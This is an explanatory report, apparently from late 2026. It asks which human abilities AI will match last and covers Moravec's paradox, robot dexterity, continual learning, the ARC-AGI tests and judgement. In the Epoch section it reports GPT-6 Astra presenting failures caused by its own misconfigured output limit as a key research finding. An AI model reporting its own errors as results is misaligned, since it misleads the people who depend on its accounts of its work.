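| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
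|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics with automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation with reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics improved conversation, but only up to a point. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from a range of subjects, was no better at conversation. Training on conversation improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. An AI judged the conversations, so the high scores in the last row may partly reflect preferences that the judge and the reward model share. Longer answers and heavier formatting don't explain the difference, which remained when Yin and colleagues corrected for both on one of the tests.

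One founder of a company that sells training environments told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create, but that training on them doesn't transfer as well to other abilities. Another interviewee thought demand for these tasks might be shrinking.

In 2025 Toner guessed that companies would find automatic checks for only a small share of the tasks they want AI to do, but that a few hundred or thousand hand-picked examples in each new area would be enough for much of the rest. Yin and colleagues' results fit the first part of her guess better than the second. About 1,000 prompts produced most of the gain in mathematics and programming, but conversation kept improving as they added more prompts. Abilities without automatic checks may therefore need much more training specific to them before AI matches people.

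## Perception and physical skill

If data and feedback determine the order in which AI matches human abilities, physical skill should come late, because the web contains little data on how people move and a robot can practise only as fast as its arms can move. But roboticists noticed the delay decades before anyone trained a large language model, and they attributed it to evolution rather than a shortage of data. How long the delay will last depends partly on which explanation is right.

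### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers do as well as adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but very hard, if not impossible, to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old child. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes the passage. People now use the name "Moravec's paradox" for the broader claim that what is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa.

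*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how researchers at MIT and Stanford connected television cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Programs that only reasoned did about as well as first-year college students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. Moravec estimated that an average computer in 1991 was a million times more capable than a person at arithmetic, about equally capable in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world.

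In his 1998 article on the brain's computing power, Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape whose peaks are people's greatest strengths, and computers to a flood slowly rising over it. He thought the water had reached the foothills and would cover the peaks within another half-century, or by about 2048.

| Height | Ability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowlands | Arithmetic, rote memorisation | Machines have been far ahead for decades |
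| Foothills | Chess | A computer beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Foothills | Theorem proving | AI proved famous open conjectures in 2026 |
| Peaks | Locomotion | Robots can outrun people on a track, but many have had trouble with stairs |
| Peaks | Hand-eye coordination | Robots are well behind people at most tasks |
| Peaks | Social interaction | AI has conversed fluently since about 2023, but few good tests cover its other social skills |

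Moravec was right about hand-eye coordination, but his predictions fit language much less well. He expected machines to "interact as intelligently as any human on any subject" only once they had matched the human abilities that are hardest for machines. But chatbots could hold a fluent conversation on nearly any subject about three years before AI could do serious mathematical research. He also thought machines were already catching up with humans at theorem proving, because in 1996 a program had proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. AI took another thirty years to prove such conjectures regularly.

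Even Moravec underestimated how far behind robots would be. In 1991 he expected the first general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010, and thought some would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. He expected robots that could reason like people to follow in the 2030s.

### The evolutionary argument

Moravec explained the paradox by how long ago the skills evolved. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he thought it seems hard only because people are still bad at it.

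Ege Erdil thinks age can't be the whole explanation. In a December 2024 essay for Epoch AI, he notes that basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. His own explanation starts with how much evolution could have built into the brain. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, or 100 terabytes at one byte each. He puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes, 250,000 times less. The genome is therefore too small to contain finished skills, so it can specify only the brain's general layout, its learning procedure and some basic instincts, and each person has to learn the rest.

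Erdil infers, as he does in his later essay on computing power, that the brain must have better algorithms wherever AI is still behind people. The brain doesn't have better algorithms for everything, since a language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer hard questions about them.

Natural selection should have produced excellent algorithms for a skill that meets two criteria:

1. The skill is old, so selection had time to refine it.
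2. Doing it better helped an animal to survive or reproduce, so selection had a reason to refine it.

Seeing and moving meet both criteria. Abstract reasoning fails the first, and communication fails the second because an animal gains little from communicating well when others of its species do it badly.

This also explains why the paradox surprises people. People judge a skill's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else, and natural selection leaves little variation in the skills it has refined, so those skills seem easy. Nobody expects genes to make one person's metabolism ten times as efficient as another's, but a gap that large in mathematical research is quite possible. Erdil's rough rule is that the further the best people are ahead of a typical person with the same training, the sooner AI should be able to do the task.

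He expected early automation of the abstract parts of mathematics and science (including AI research), software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and much of what senior managers do remotely. He expected automating the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to take longer. He didn't think working in person would protect teachers and pharmacists, because their jobs don't need complex perception or movement.

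Two years later, his forecasts for mathematics and software look very accurate. The first reasoning models, which had already appeared, gave him some help, but most of the researchers surveyed a year before he made his forecasts were badly wrong about mathematics.

The argument that older skills are harder for AI holds up less well within perception and movement. Sight is among the oldest skills people have, but AI became good at recognising objects around 2012, roughly a decade before it could hold a conversation. Running is easier for robots than skilled use of the hands, even though it is far older and evolution should have refined it more. According to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026), a robot at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. The fastest robot a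 year earlier had needed more than 20 seconds. A co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence told the same publication that picking up a can of Coke is still very difficult.

Another roboticist explained it more simply by saying that when a robot dances, "the floor doesn't do anything". A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water all respond differently to a hand, and their responses are hard to predict or simulate. Erdil could reply that his theory allows for this, because plentiful data can make up for worse algorithms, and robots can get plenty of practice at running in simulation. That defence is reasonable, but it means the order in which machines match the old skills depends on how much data is available for each, and evolution explains only why machines need so much data.

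### Has anyone tested the paradox?

In a fact check for AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan found no evidence that anyone had tested Moravec's paradox. A proper test would measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then check whether the two are related. He thinks the paradox seems true because researchers talk about only some tasks.

Suppose there are 1,000 tasks. A quarter are easy for both people and AI, such as judging how bright an image is, and a quarter are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Another quarter are easy only for people, and the rest are easy only for AI. Among all 1,000, half of the tasks that people find easy are hard for AI, and so are half of those that people find hard, so there is no paradox. But tasks that are easy for both are boring, and nobody makes progress on those that are hard for both. If researchers discuss only the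 other 500, the tasks that are easy for people are exactly the ones that are hard for AI.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Reasoning may have evolved recently, but it builds on much older abilities, and abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without them. The reasoning programs Moravec admired worked in small worlds with fixed rules and failed outside them. Narayanan suspects that how well AI reasons depends on whether it can get quick, accurate feedback, which it can in chess but not in law. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 fit this suspicion, because a computer can check a proof.

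He warns that the paradox gives false comfort about robots. People cited computer vision as another example of it until a breakthrough around 2012 and 2013. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind that breakthrough in the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared, but lacked the hardware to use them.

Narayanan is right that the paradox is a poor general law, but his point about selection matters less for which ability AI will match last. AI has already matched people at the tasks that are easy for both, so none of those can be last. Nobody can reliably predict stock prices, so there is no human ability there for AI to match. The remaining candidates are tasks that some people can do and AI can't. Many of these are easy for people, like loading a dishwasher, but others, like surgery, take years of training.

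Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tried to turn the paradox into a measurement. He took about 19,000 tasks from the US government's database of occupations and had three AI models score each from 0 to 2 on four factors:

- how much people differ in how well they do it
- how much training data exists
- how much of the skill people can't put into words
- whether the brain has better algorithms for it than AI

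He averaged the four scores and counted each occupation's core tasks twice. Management, science and technical jobs were the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs were the least. The index correlated at 0.72 with an earlier one based on how much time GPT-4 could save workers.

This doesn't answer Narayanan. The list of tasks is an improvement, because it covers the whole labour market and AI researchers didn't choose it. But nobody measured how hard any task was for people or for AI. The models scored the tasks on factors Schaal took from Erdil's theory, so the agreement between the index and Erdil's predictions is close to circular. Schaal acknowledges that the examples in his prompts may have influenced the scores. The correlation of 0.72 mostly shows that language models give similar answers when asked similar questions about the same jobs. A real test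 would have people, AI systems and robots attempt a random sample of the 19,000 tasks.

### Robots in homes and factories

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) rated 14 tasks in February by how close robots were to doing them in practice without human control.

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking and placing varied warehouse items; inspecting things underwater |
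| Limited real-world use | Carrying a person through a large building; delivering food |
| Works in the lab | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Works in the lab with serious limits | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

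Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks and stows warehouse items, was close to human speed, and roboticists put the reliability of such warehouse robots above 99%. But Vulcan stands in one place in an area without people. Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places without much retraining. Robots can still do a lot of work without it. In a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant, Figure's humanoid robots moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly one every 50 seconds, but they did the same job in the same factory throughout.

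Robots quickly got better at working in unfamiliar places during 2026, at least when folding laundry. In July the startup Sunday Robotics reported that its wheeled robot Memo had folded laundry with a 99.1% success rate in homes it had never entered (News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026)). The garments ranged from baby clothes to 8XL shirts. If that is the rate for each garment, Memo would fold a basket of 30 without a failure about three times in four. Sunday was also teaching Memo to vacuum, put away toys, fasten zips and make coffee, but didn't consider it reliable at any of these yet.

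Robots succeed much less often at longer chores. In September, Figure sent humanoid robots into 30 unfamiliar homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to tidy living rooms, fold towels and put them away, and make beds. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. If each chore has that chance of success, a robot would finish all three only about 18% of the time. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that a household product would also have to be safe around children, pets and hot appliances.

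Figure's comparison is good evidence that a shortage of data holds robots back. When Figure skipped the initial training on its recordings of human behaviour and kept the other training conditions the same, the model succeeded in only 9% of trials.

A robot's success in one home is weak evidence that it will succeed in another. In the simulations of *HomeLoop* (2026), a robot controlled by Google's language model Gemma passed 11 tasks in one house, then failed nine of them in at least one of ten others. This many failures can occur even with a high success rate, since a robot that succeeds at a task in 85% of homes has about an 80% chance of failing in at least one of ten. But some of the mistakes were strange, such as switching off the stove while someone was cooking, which the robot did in seven of the eight homes where it could happen.

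### Skill with the hands

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 household challenges that he thought would require real advances, including using a key, turning a sock inside out and peeling an orange. Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) described robots that had done most of them. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated what's possible with vision-only robots."

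The robots succeeded 52% of the time on average and took 4 to 10 times as long as a person on nearly every task. The sock task required 176 successful demonstrations by a person controlling the robot. In January 2026 Holson published a harder list, which includes hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI could not find an announced solution to any task on that list.

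Physical Intelligence attributes the paradox to a shortage of data. Nobody posts instructions for how to move an arm when scrubbing a greasy pan, because people already know how to do it but can't explain it. A model that hadn't first been trained on a wide range of robot data failed all of Holson's tasks, even after training on them.

A robot could be slow because its body is clumsy or because it is poorly controlled. To separate the two causes, Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, had people and AI models use the same robot arm to move wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. He calculated the average time per item for the people and for each model, counting 240 seconds for any item the operator lost beyond recovery. The best of four publicly available models took about seven times as long as the people. Both used the same two-fingered gripper, so the hardware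 can't explain the difference.

In at least one case, AI has done as well as people using the same equipment. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that folded laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although its training included no examples of those arms folding anything. It succeeded as often as expert operators, who had an average of 375 hours' experience controlling robots but were also trying the task on those arms for the first time. The result is about success rate, not speed, and most people fold laundry with their own hands, which are far better tools.

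Developers have also used general-purpose language models to control robots. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes a November 2026 test in which nine leading models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid. All nine got full marks for finding their way through a warehouse. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, with 71 points out of 100, and also played a toy piano perfectly. But no model got any laundry into a washing machine, and together the models placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher.

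They seem to struggle more with handling objects than with knowing what to do. On RoboDojo, another simulated test, GPT-6 Astra did very well at tasks such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number but struggled with precise movements. The best specialised robot models had the opposite strengths (Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*). Astra's high rank therefore depended on how many tasks of each kind the test contained.

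A combination of the two kinds of model might do much better than either. Simulations already show rapid gains on some tasks. *EmbodiedRSI* (2026) reports 71.3% success on kitchen tasks that combine familiar skills in new ways, compared with 40.1% for the best earlier method. In *PyRUA-REAL* (2026), one round of improvement raised success at stacking bowls from 0% to 86% and at fastening screws from 9% to 82%, both in layouts the system hadn't seen. It raised success at plugging in a charger only from 11% to 23%, and at inserting a key from 0% to 18%.

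Better control software can improve a robot's performance even when the model stays the same. In an experiment with real robot arms, changes to the software around Astra raised its success at standing three bottles upright from five attempts in ten to all ten. The changes also cut the median time from 16.6 minutes to 4, according to Laurente-Ticong, though a person would need only a few seconds.

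Moravec compared the machines of 1988 with a one-year-old. In *Physical Learning for Robotics*, Posa (2025) still thought robots couldn't match a toddler's dexterity. Memo's handling of laundry suggests that they now can in some tasks. But wiring a house would require many such skills at once, and researchers in 2023 estimated that robots were 17 years away from doing it. Understanding AI predicts that it will take many years, perhaps decades, before robots can work for hours without breaking down and do jobs such as rebuilding an engine. Current demonstrations last several minutes at most.

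### Driving and seeing

Driving needs fast perception and movement, but AI has become good at it sooner than at housework. Narayanan writes that self-driving cars are already much safer than human drivers, more than 15 years after Waymo began testing its cars on public roads. They still operate only in certain areas, sometimes with people monitoring them. So AI has matched people at driving safely in those areas, but not at driving anywhere a person could.

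Rivière and Denain think robots are better at getting around than at handling things because small errors matter less. A robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. A car also only has to avoid touching anything except the road. This is a better explanation than evolution for the early success of self-driving cars.

Machine vision is now good enough for driving and for recognising most objects, but AI is less reliable at reasoning about what it sees. GPT-6.2 Astra does well at simple visual questions, such as counting blocks, but reasoning about objects in space was one of AI's weakest abilities in published capability profiles of earlier models. One possible cause is that, as Physical Intelligence notes, models learn about images mostly from captions and labels. A model can learn from a caption that there is a cup on the table, but rarely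 what will happen if someone pulls the tablecloth.

People usually know such things without calculating, an ability psychologists call intuitive physics. In an addition to the November test of simulated humanoids, the researchers told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine broke it at least once. This is weak evidence about their intuitive physics, because a model may correctly predict that a dish will break and still fail to control the hand holding it.

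### Does physical skill count as intellect?

Daniela Rus, a roboticist at MIT, treats control of a body as a form of intelligence in *To Interact With the Real World AI Will Gain Physical Intelligence* (Rus, 2025). She describes "physical intelligence" as a way for AI to turn commands into real-world action and keep adapting as conditions change. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also include control of a body or robot in their list of cognitive faculties, but Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills out of their definition of AGI.

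Ordinary usage supports leaving physical skills out of intelligence, since people don't call someone less intelligent for being clumsy or losing the use of their hands. But Erdil's point about variation gives a reason to distrust ordinary usage. People use "intelligent" mainly to distinguish one person from another, and nearly everyone can pick up a glass, so they wouldn't call that skill intelligence even if it required a lot of thinking.

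A robot can fail at a physical task because of its body or because of how that body is controlled. Physical Intelligence's robot couldn't do one of Holson's tasks, turning a dress shirt the right way out and hanging it up, because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve. That is a limitation of its body, not its intellect. In Arkhangelskiy's comparison, people and models used the same arm, and the people did better because they were better at judging where to grip, noticing when an object was slipping and correcting their movements. If choosing a chess move is cognitive because it turns information into a good decision, these skills seem to be cognitive too.

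On that view, skilled use of the hands in unfamiliar places is a cognitive ability, and as of December 2026 it is a strong candidate for the last one AI will match. Even without that view, the survey definition of high-level machine intelligence includes it, because that definition covers every task that workers do. If the list is limited to what a person can do at a computer, the last ability must be a different one, although the list would still include judging from a video whether a stack of plates is about to fall.

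## Learning from experience

Learning on the job is a leading candidate for the last skill AI will match in computer work. It involves several abilities. A new clerk in an accounts office might work out from one invoice how an awkward supplier numbers its orders, which is learning from few examples. Remembering this a week later is retention. After six months she is much quicker, because she has kept hundreds of such lessons and knows which ones matter.

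People normally do all of this together, so it can seem like one ability. The last part can matter a great deal. METR's staff, for example, fixed problems in its software many times faster than capable contractors who were new to it.

### What a model keeps

Leading models are good at learning from a few examples. If a request includes three invoices with the correct entries, the model can usually handle a fourth in the same way. But the examples are only in the text it is working from and don't change its parameters. It therefore retains nothing after the session, which is why GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories.

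Developers imitate retention with software around the model. The simplest way is to keep the whole record in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. When the window fills, the software can have the model summarise the record and continue from the summary, a step developers call compaction. The model can also write notes to a file and read them at the start of the next session. With retrieval, the software stores documents outside the window, searches them for passages related to the current request, and adds those passages to the window.

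These methods work less well over long periods. A job that involves reading, hearing or writing a total of 20,000 words a day would fill a million-token context window in 37 working days, at about three-quarters of a word per token. Summaries leave out details that seemed unimportant at the time, and a search helps only if something prompts the model to look. Written notes also can't capture what nobody can put into words, such as how hard to pull when turning a sock inside out.

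### Changing the parameters

The alternative is to keep training the model after its release, storing what it learns in its parameters. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting. Each parameter contributes to many skills, and training on new examples changes parameters to reduce the error on those examples, even if this damages other skills. The original training avoids this by mixing all subjects together. Developers can do something similar later by mixing old examples in with the new ones, but *CLaaS* (2026) cites research suggesting that forgetting gets worse as language models get larger.

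O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured forgetting in a very simple case. They taught a small open model twenty invented facts, one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then tested the model with new questions about the first nineteen facts. Some tested recall of a fact, and others required the model to use it, for example to say whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen.

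The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when its training only repeated each fact in two formats, and 46% when the training used 24 varied examples of each fact. The original model got 91% with the relevant fact in its prompt, although its answers were marked more leniently. Putting the fact in the prompt therefore seems to have worked much better than any of the training methods.

Whether an early fact survived depended on how the researchers taught the later facts, and little on how they had taught the early one. In a separate experiment, they taught one fact and then ten more. The model still answered 44–48% of the questions about the first fact if they used varied examples for those ten, compared with 8–9% if they used repeated statements. Some of the forgetting also seems to be a failure to use information that is still there. In 54 cases where the model trained on repeated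 statements failed every question about a fact, it still gave the sentence stating that fact a higher probability than it had before learning it. A median of 69% of the original increase remained, measured on a logarithmic scale.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on another small model, including methods that only rewrite the model's instructions or notes. The researchers gave the model three unrelated tasks in turn: using software tools, answering questions about finance, and answering questions about biology. One way they measured forgetting was

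backward transfer = average of (score at the end − score just after learning the task)

with the average taken over every task except the last. If a model fell from 70% to 50% on the first task and from 60% to 58% on the second, its backward transfer would be −11 points.

One method, GEPA, repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. It improved the finance results by almost 40%, but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Another method, self-distillation, trains the model on the new task while penalising it for moving too far from its previous version's predictions. It was the only method that left the model at or above its starting level on all three tasks.

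The same penalty makes it harder to replace an outdated belief. The researchers tested this with facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia and called the failure to update "catastrophic memorizing". Reinforcement learning adapted best to the changed facts but was sensitive to errors in the reward. No method was best at everything, and the researchers concluded that continual learning is not a single capability.

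Both studies used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the best ones, and AI companies may have better unpublished methods. Even a method that worked perfectly would complicate certification. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a model in use is the loss of its certification, because the safety reviews, test results and outside approvals all apply to one particular set of parameters. A developer whose model learned separately for each of a thousand customers would have a thousand models to check. *In-Cell Learning* proposes updates that leave the released file unchanged, but the model will still behave differently once it has learned something, so an unchanged file is a weaker assurance than unchanged behaviour.

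### How much experience people and models need

Children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to research by Warstadt and colleagues that Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) cite in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. That is at most about 21,000 words a day. They put the text used to train language models at 1,000 to 10,000 times as much, and the largest training sets now go well beyond that. A set of ten trillion tokens contains about 7.5 trillion words, or 75,000 times the child's total.

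The comparison is unfair to models in some ways. A child also sees and touches what people are talking about, and can ask questions. The model's training text also covers organic chemistry, contract law and dozens of languages, which a 13-year-old hasn't learned. But how much models learn doesn't fully explain the difference. When researchers limit the training text to what a child might hear, even systems designed for the purpose rarely match models trained on far more text.

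Some people think a model's training should be compared with evolution and childhood together, because a newborn brain is already the product of hundreds of millions of years of trial and error, while a model starts from random numbers. The usual reply is that the genome is too small to pass on much of what evolution learned. Ege Erdil puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes. As text, the words a child hears would take up roughly 530 megabytes, and ten trillion training tokens about 40 million. If the entire genome counts as data, the model still gets about 43,000 times as much data as the child, down from 75,000 times.

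This reply shows that the genome can't contain much knowledge, but even a small amount of information can take a lot of searching to find. If the genome specifies an excellent way of learning, evolution's contribution could be enormous even though it takes up little space. Both sides can therefore be right, because one is asking how much experience it takes to produce a good learner from nothing, and the other is asking how quickly the finished learner picks things up. The second question matters more for what AI can do at work, because an employer cares only how many mistakes a model makes before it learns the job, not how much text it was trained on.

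### The ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills, designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure learning of this second kind. To compare people and machines fairly, the tests require only knowledge that nearly everyone has from early childhood, such as that objects persist and can block one another. In the first version, from 2019, a test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same format with harder rules. On average, people take about 30 seconds per puzzle in the first version and five minutes in the second.

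For several years, AI systems failed most of these puzzles. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the first set by searching through combinations of hand-written rules. In 2024, a system scored 53.5% using test-time training, which briefly updates a model's parameters on the examples it is given. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 98.5% on the first test and 95.8% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

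Some of that improvement may come from practice on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour numbering in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the numbering or the test's name.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The games contain no instructions, words or numbers. In one, the player has to discover that one key rotates a container and another pours paint, then use both to copy a picture in the corner of the screen. Each game has several levels, and in later ones the player has to combine what they learned earlier.

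The score depends on how many actions the player takes:

level score = (actions a good human player needed ÷ actions the AI needed)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level. Later levels count for more, so the first level of a five-level game is worth one-fifteenth of the total. The best score in March 2026 was 0.5%. A system would get that score if it completed the first level as efficiently as a person in one game out of thirteen and completed no other levels.

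The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes what went wrong in 160 attempts by two models that spring. In the paint game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had identified both the rotation and the pouring by its sixth move but never combined them. GPT-5.5 labeled a game about combining keys as probably the arcade game Breakout and played accordingly. The models identified details well enough but fell back on what they had seen in training.

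Scores then rose very quickly. The table combines ARC Prize's results with those in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Company's own setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
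| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

### What the two setups measure

The model's parameters stay fixed in both setups. The setups differ in what the software carries from one move to the next. In the standard setup, the software carries over only the notes the model writes. In the company's own setup, it also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this matters. The official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing these two settings raised the score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

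This is fair, because people remember their own thoughts between moves and OpenAI uses the same settings in its ordinary products. Software built for particular games is a less fair test of general ability. One such program raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize now publishes both results, since the standard setup is better for comparing companies' models. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to manage without the extra help.

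The gap of about 30 points between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores suggests that the model can work out the games but doesn't always write down what it will need later. A person can finish most of these games in a few minutes, but over a year at a job an agent would depend far more on its notes, so the lower score may be the better guide to how it would do.

Neither score shows that AI is still behind most people at these games. The foundation calls the games fully solvable by humans, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones in the table. On 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra with its own setup needed fewer actions than the median person who finished the level. But the 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while the human testers earned about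 $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each they finished.

It is harder to say how far this ability extends beyond puzzles. Each game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and players don't have to retain what they learn until the next day. Companies also had six months to train their models on similar games, although the private games are deliberately unlike the public ones. High scores on such tests don't always require general ability. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.7% on a public version of ARC-AGI-2.

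Outside the test, GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial card game released after the model's training data ended. The results are therefore good evidence that AI can learn quickly in small, well-defined worlds, but almost no evidence about whether it retains what it learns over weeks or improves over months.

### How much is missing?

In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott predicted that one breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models would be enough for continual learning, without a paradigm shift such as the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They reasoned that the large companies had begun to treat memory as a priority and that promising ideas were already available. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested training models specifically to learn from their context, or updating their parameters while they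 work.

A year later, the published evidence is somewhat against them. Researchers have tried several of those ideas, and a small model still loses the ability to use more than half of twenty simple facts. One breakthrough may also not be enough if replacing old facts and keeping old skills require different kinds of updates. But a year is a short time, and the first reasoning models also surprised most people outside the companies that built them.

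Others think AI will need a new approach. The ARC Prize Foundation came close to this view in its spring 2026 paper, arguing that current models, unlike people, reason well only in subjects they know from training and where a computer can check the answers. By September a model with fixed parameters was learning unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people, so AI evidently didn't need a new approach for that. The case for a new approach is stronger for retention. O'Neill and colleagues found substantial forgetting with every training method they tried, and keeping successive updates from overlapping hardly helped.

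A third possibility is that the imitations of learning from experience are good enough. In the winning paper from ARC Prize's 2026 competition, a model could use code to search a complete history of what it had seen and done. Notes also become more useful as models get better at choosing what to write down. In the standard setup, scores rose from under 1% to 81% in eight months without any change to how models store what they learn. Developers also replace their models often. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November, and each new version can include lessons from how people used the last.

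In the comparison of eight methods, those that relied on instructions or notes quickly lost their gains when the task changed, which counts against this view. A larger model would probably keep better notes, so this objection may not last. A more serious objection is that notes can't capture every skill. An agent in an accounts office can write down how a supplier numbers its orders, and good enough notes might eventually make it as useful as an experienced clerk. But a robot that has to get better at handling wet plates will probably need to change its parameters.

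We don't know how close AI is to improving at a job the way people do, because nobody has a good test. The obvious experiment would put an AI and a new employee in the same job for six months and compare how much each improves. But new versions come out every two or three months, so the model would be out of date before the experiment ended.

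## Judgement, originality and long unsupervised work

Many people who expect AI to take over most computer work think humans will keep their lead longest in judgement, or "taste". The claim is hard to check because these words cover at least five abilities, each of which needs its own test, and AI could match some of them years before others.

| Ability | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Choosing a problem worth solving | Give a person and an AI the same budget and a free choice of problem, and compare what their results are worth some years later |
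| Recognising good work | Have both rank finished work without knowing how it later turned out |
| Producing ideas that are new and useful | Have experts compare the ideas without knowing who had them, then carry the ideas out |
| Knowing what one doesn't know | Ask hard factual questions and count wrong answers against admissions of ignorance |
| Keeping a long project on course | Set a goal, supply the materials, give no further help, and compare the result with a professional's |

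Nobody seems to have run the first test, which would take years. There is evidence on the other four, although much of it covers several at once.

### Work at Epoch AI

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks that its own staff do, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that each task had a list of requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee, and a model's score was the share it met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

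The models were further from success than this suggests. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. When Epoch asked for a graphic and supplied many examples of its style, Fable 5.1 included too much information, while Epoch's own designer produced a clean, simple chart.

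Hong published a second round in November, and again no model met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This last failure is serious because AI working unsupervised will need to recognise when its own draft is poor.

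If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose 17 points in a month. OpenAI's best model made no progress, although it had caught up with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Better benchmark scores therefore don't guarantee better judgement, but judgement can improve quickly. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

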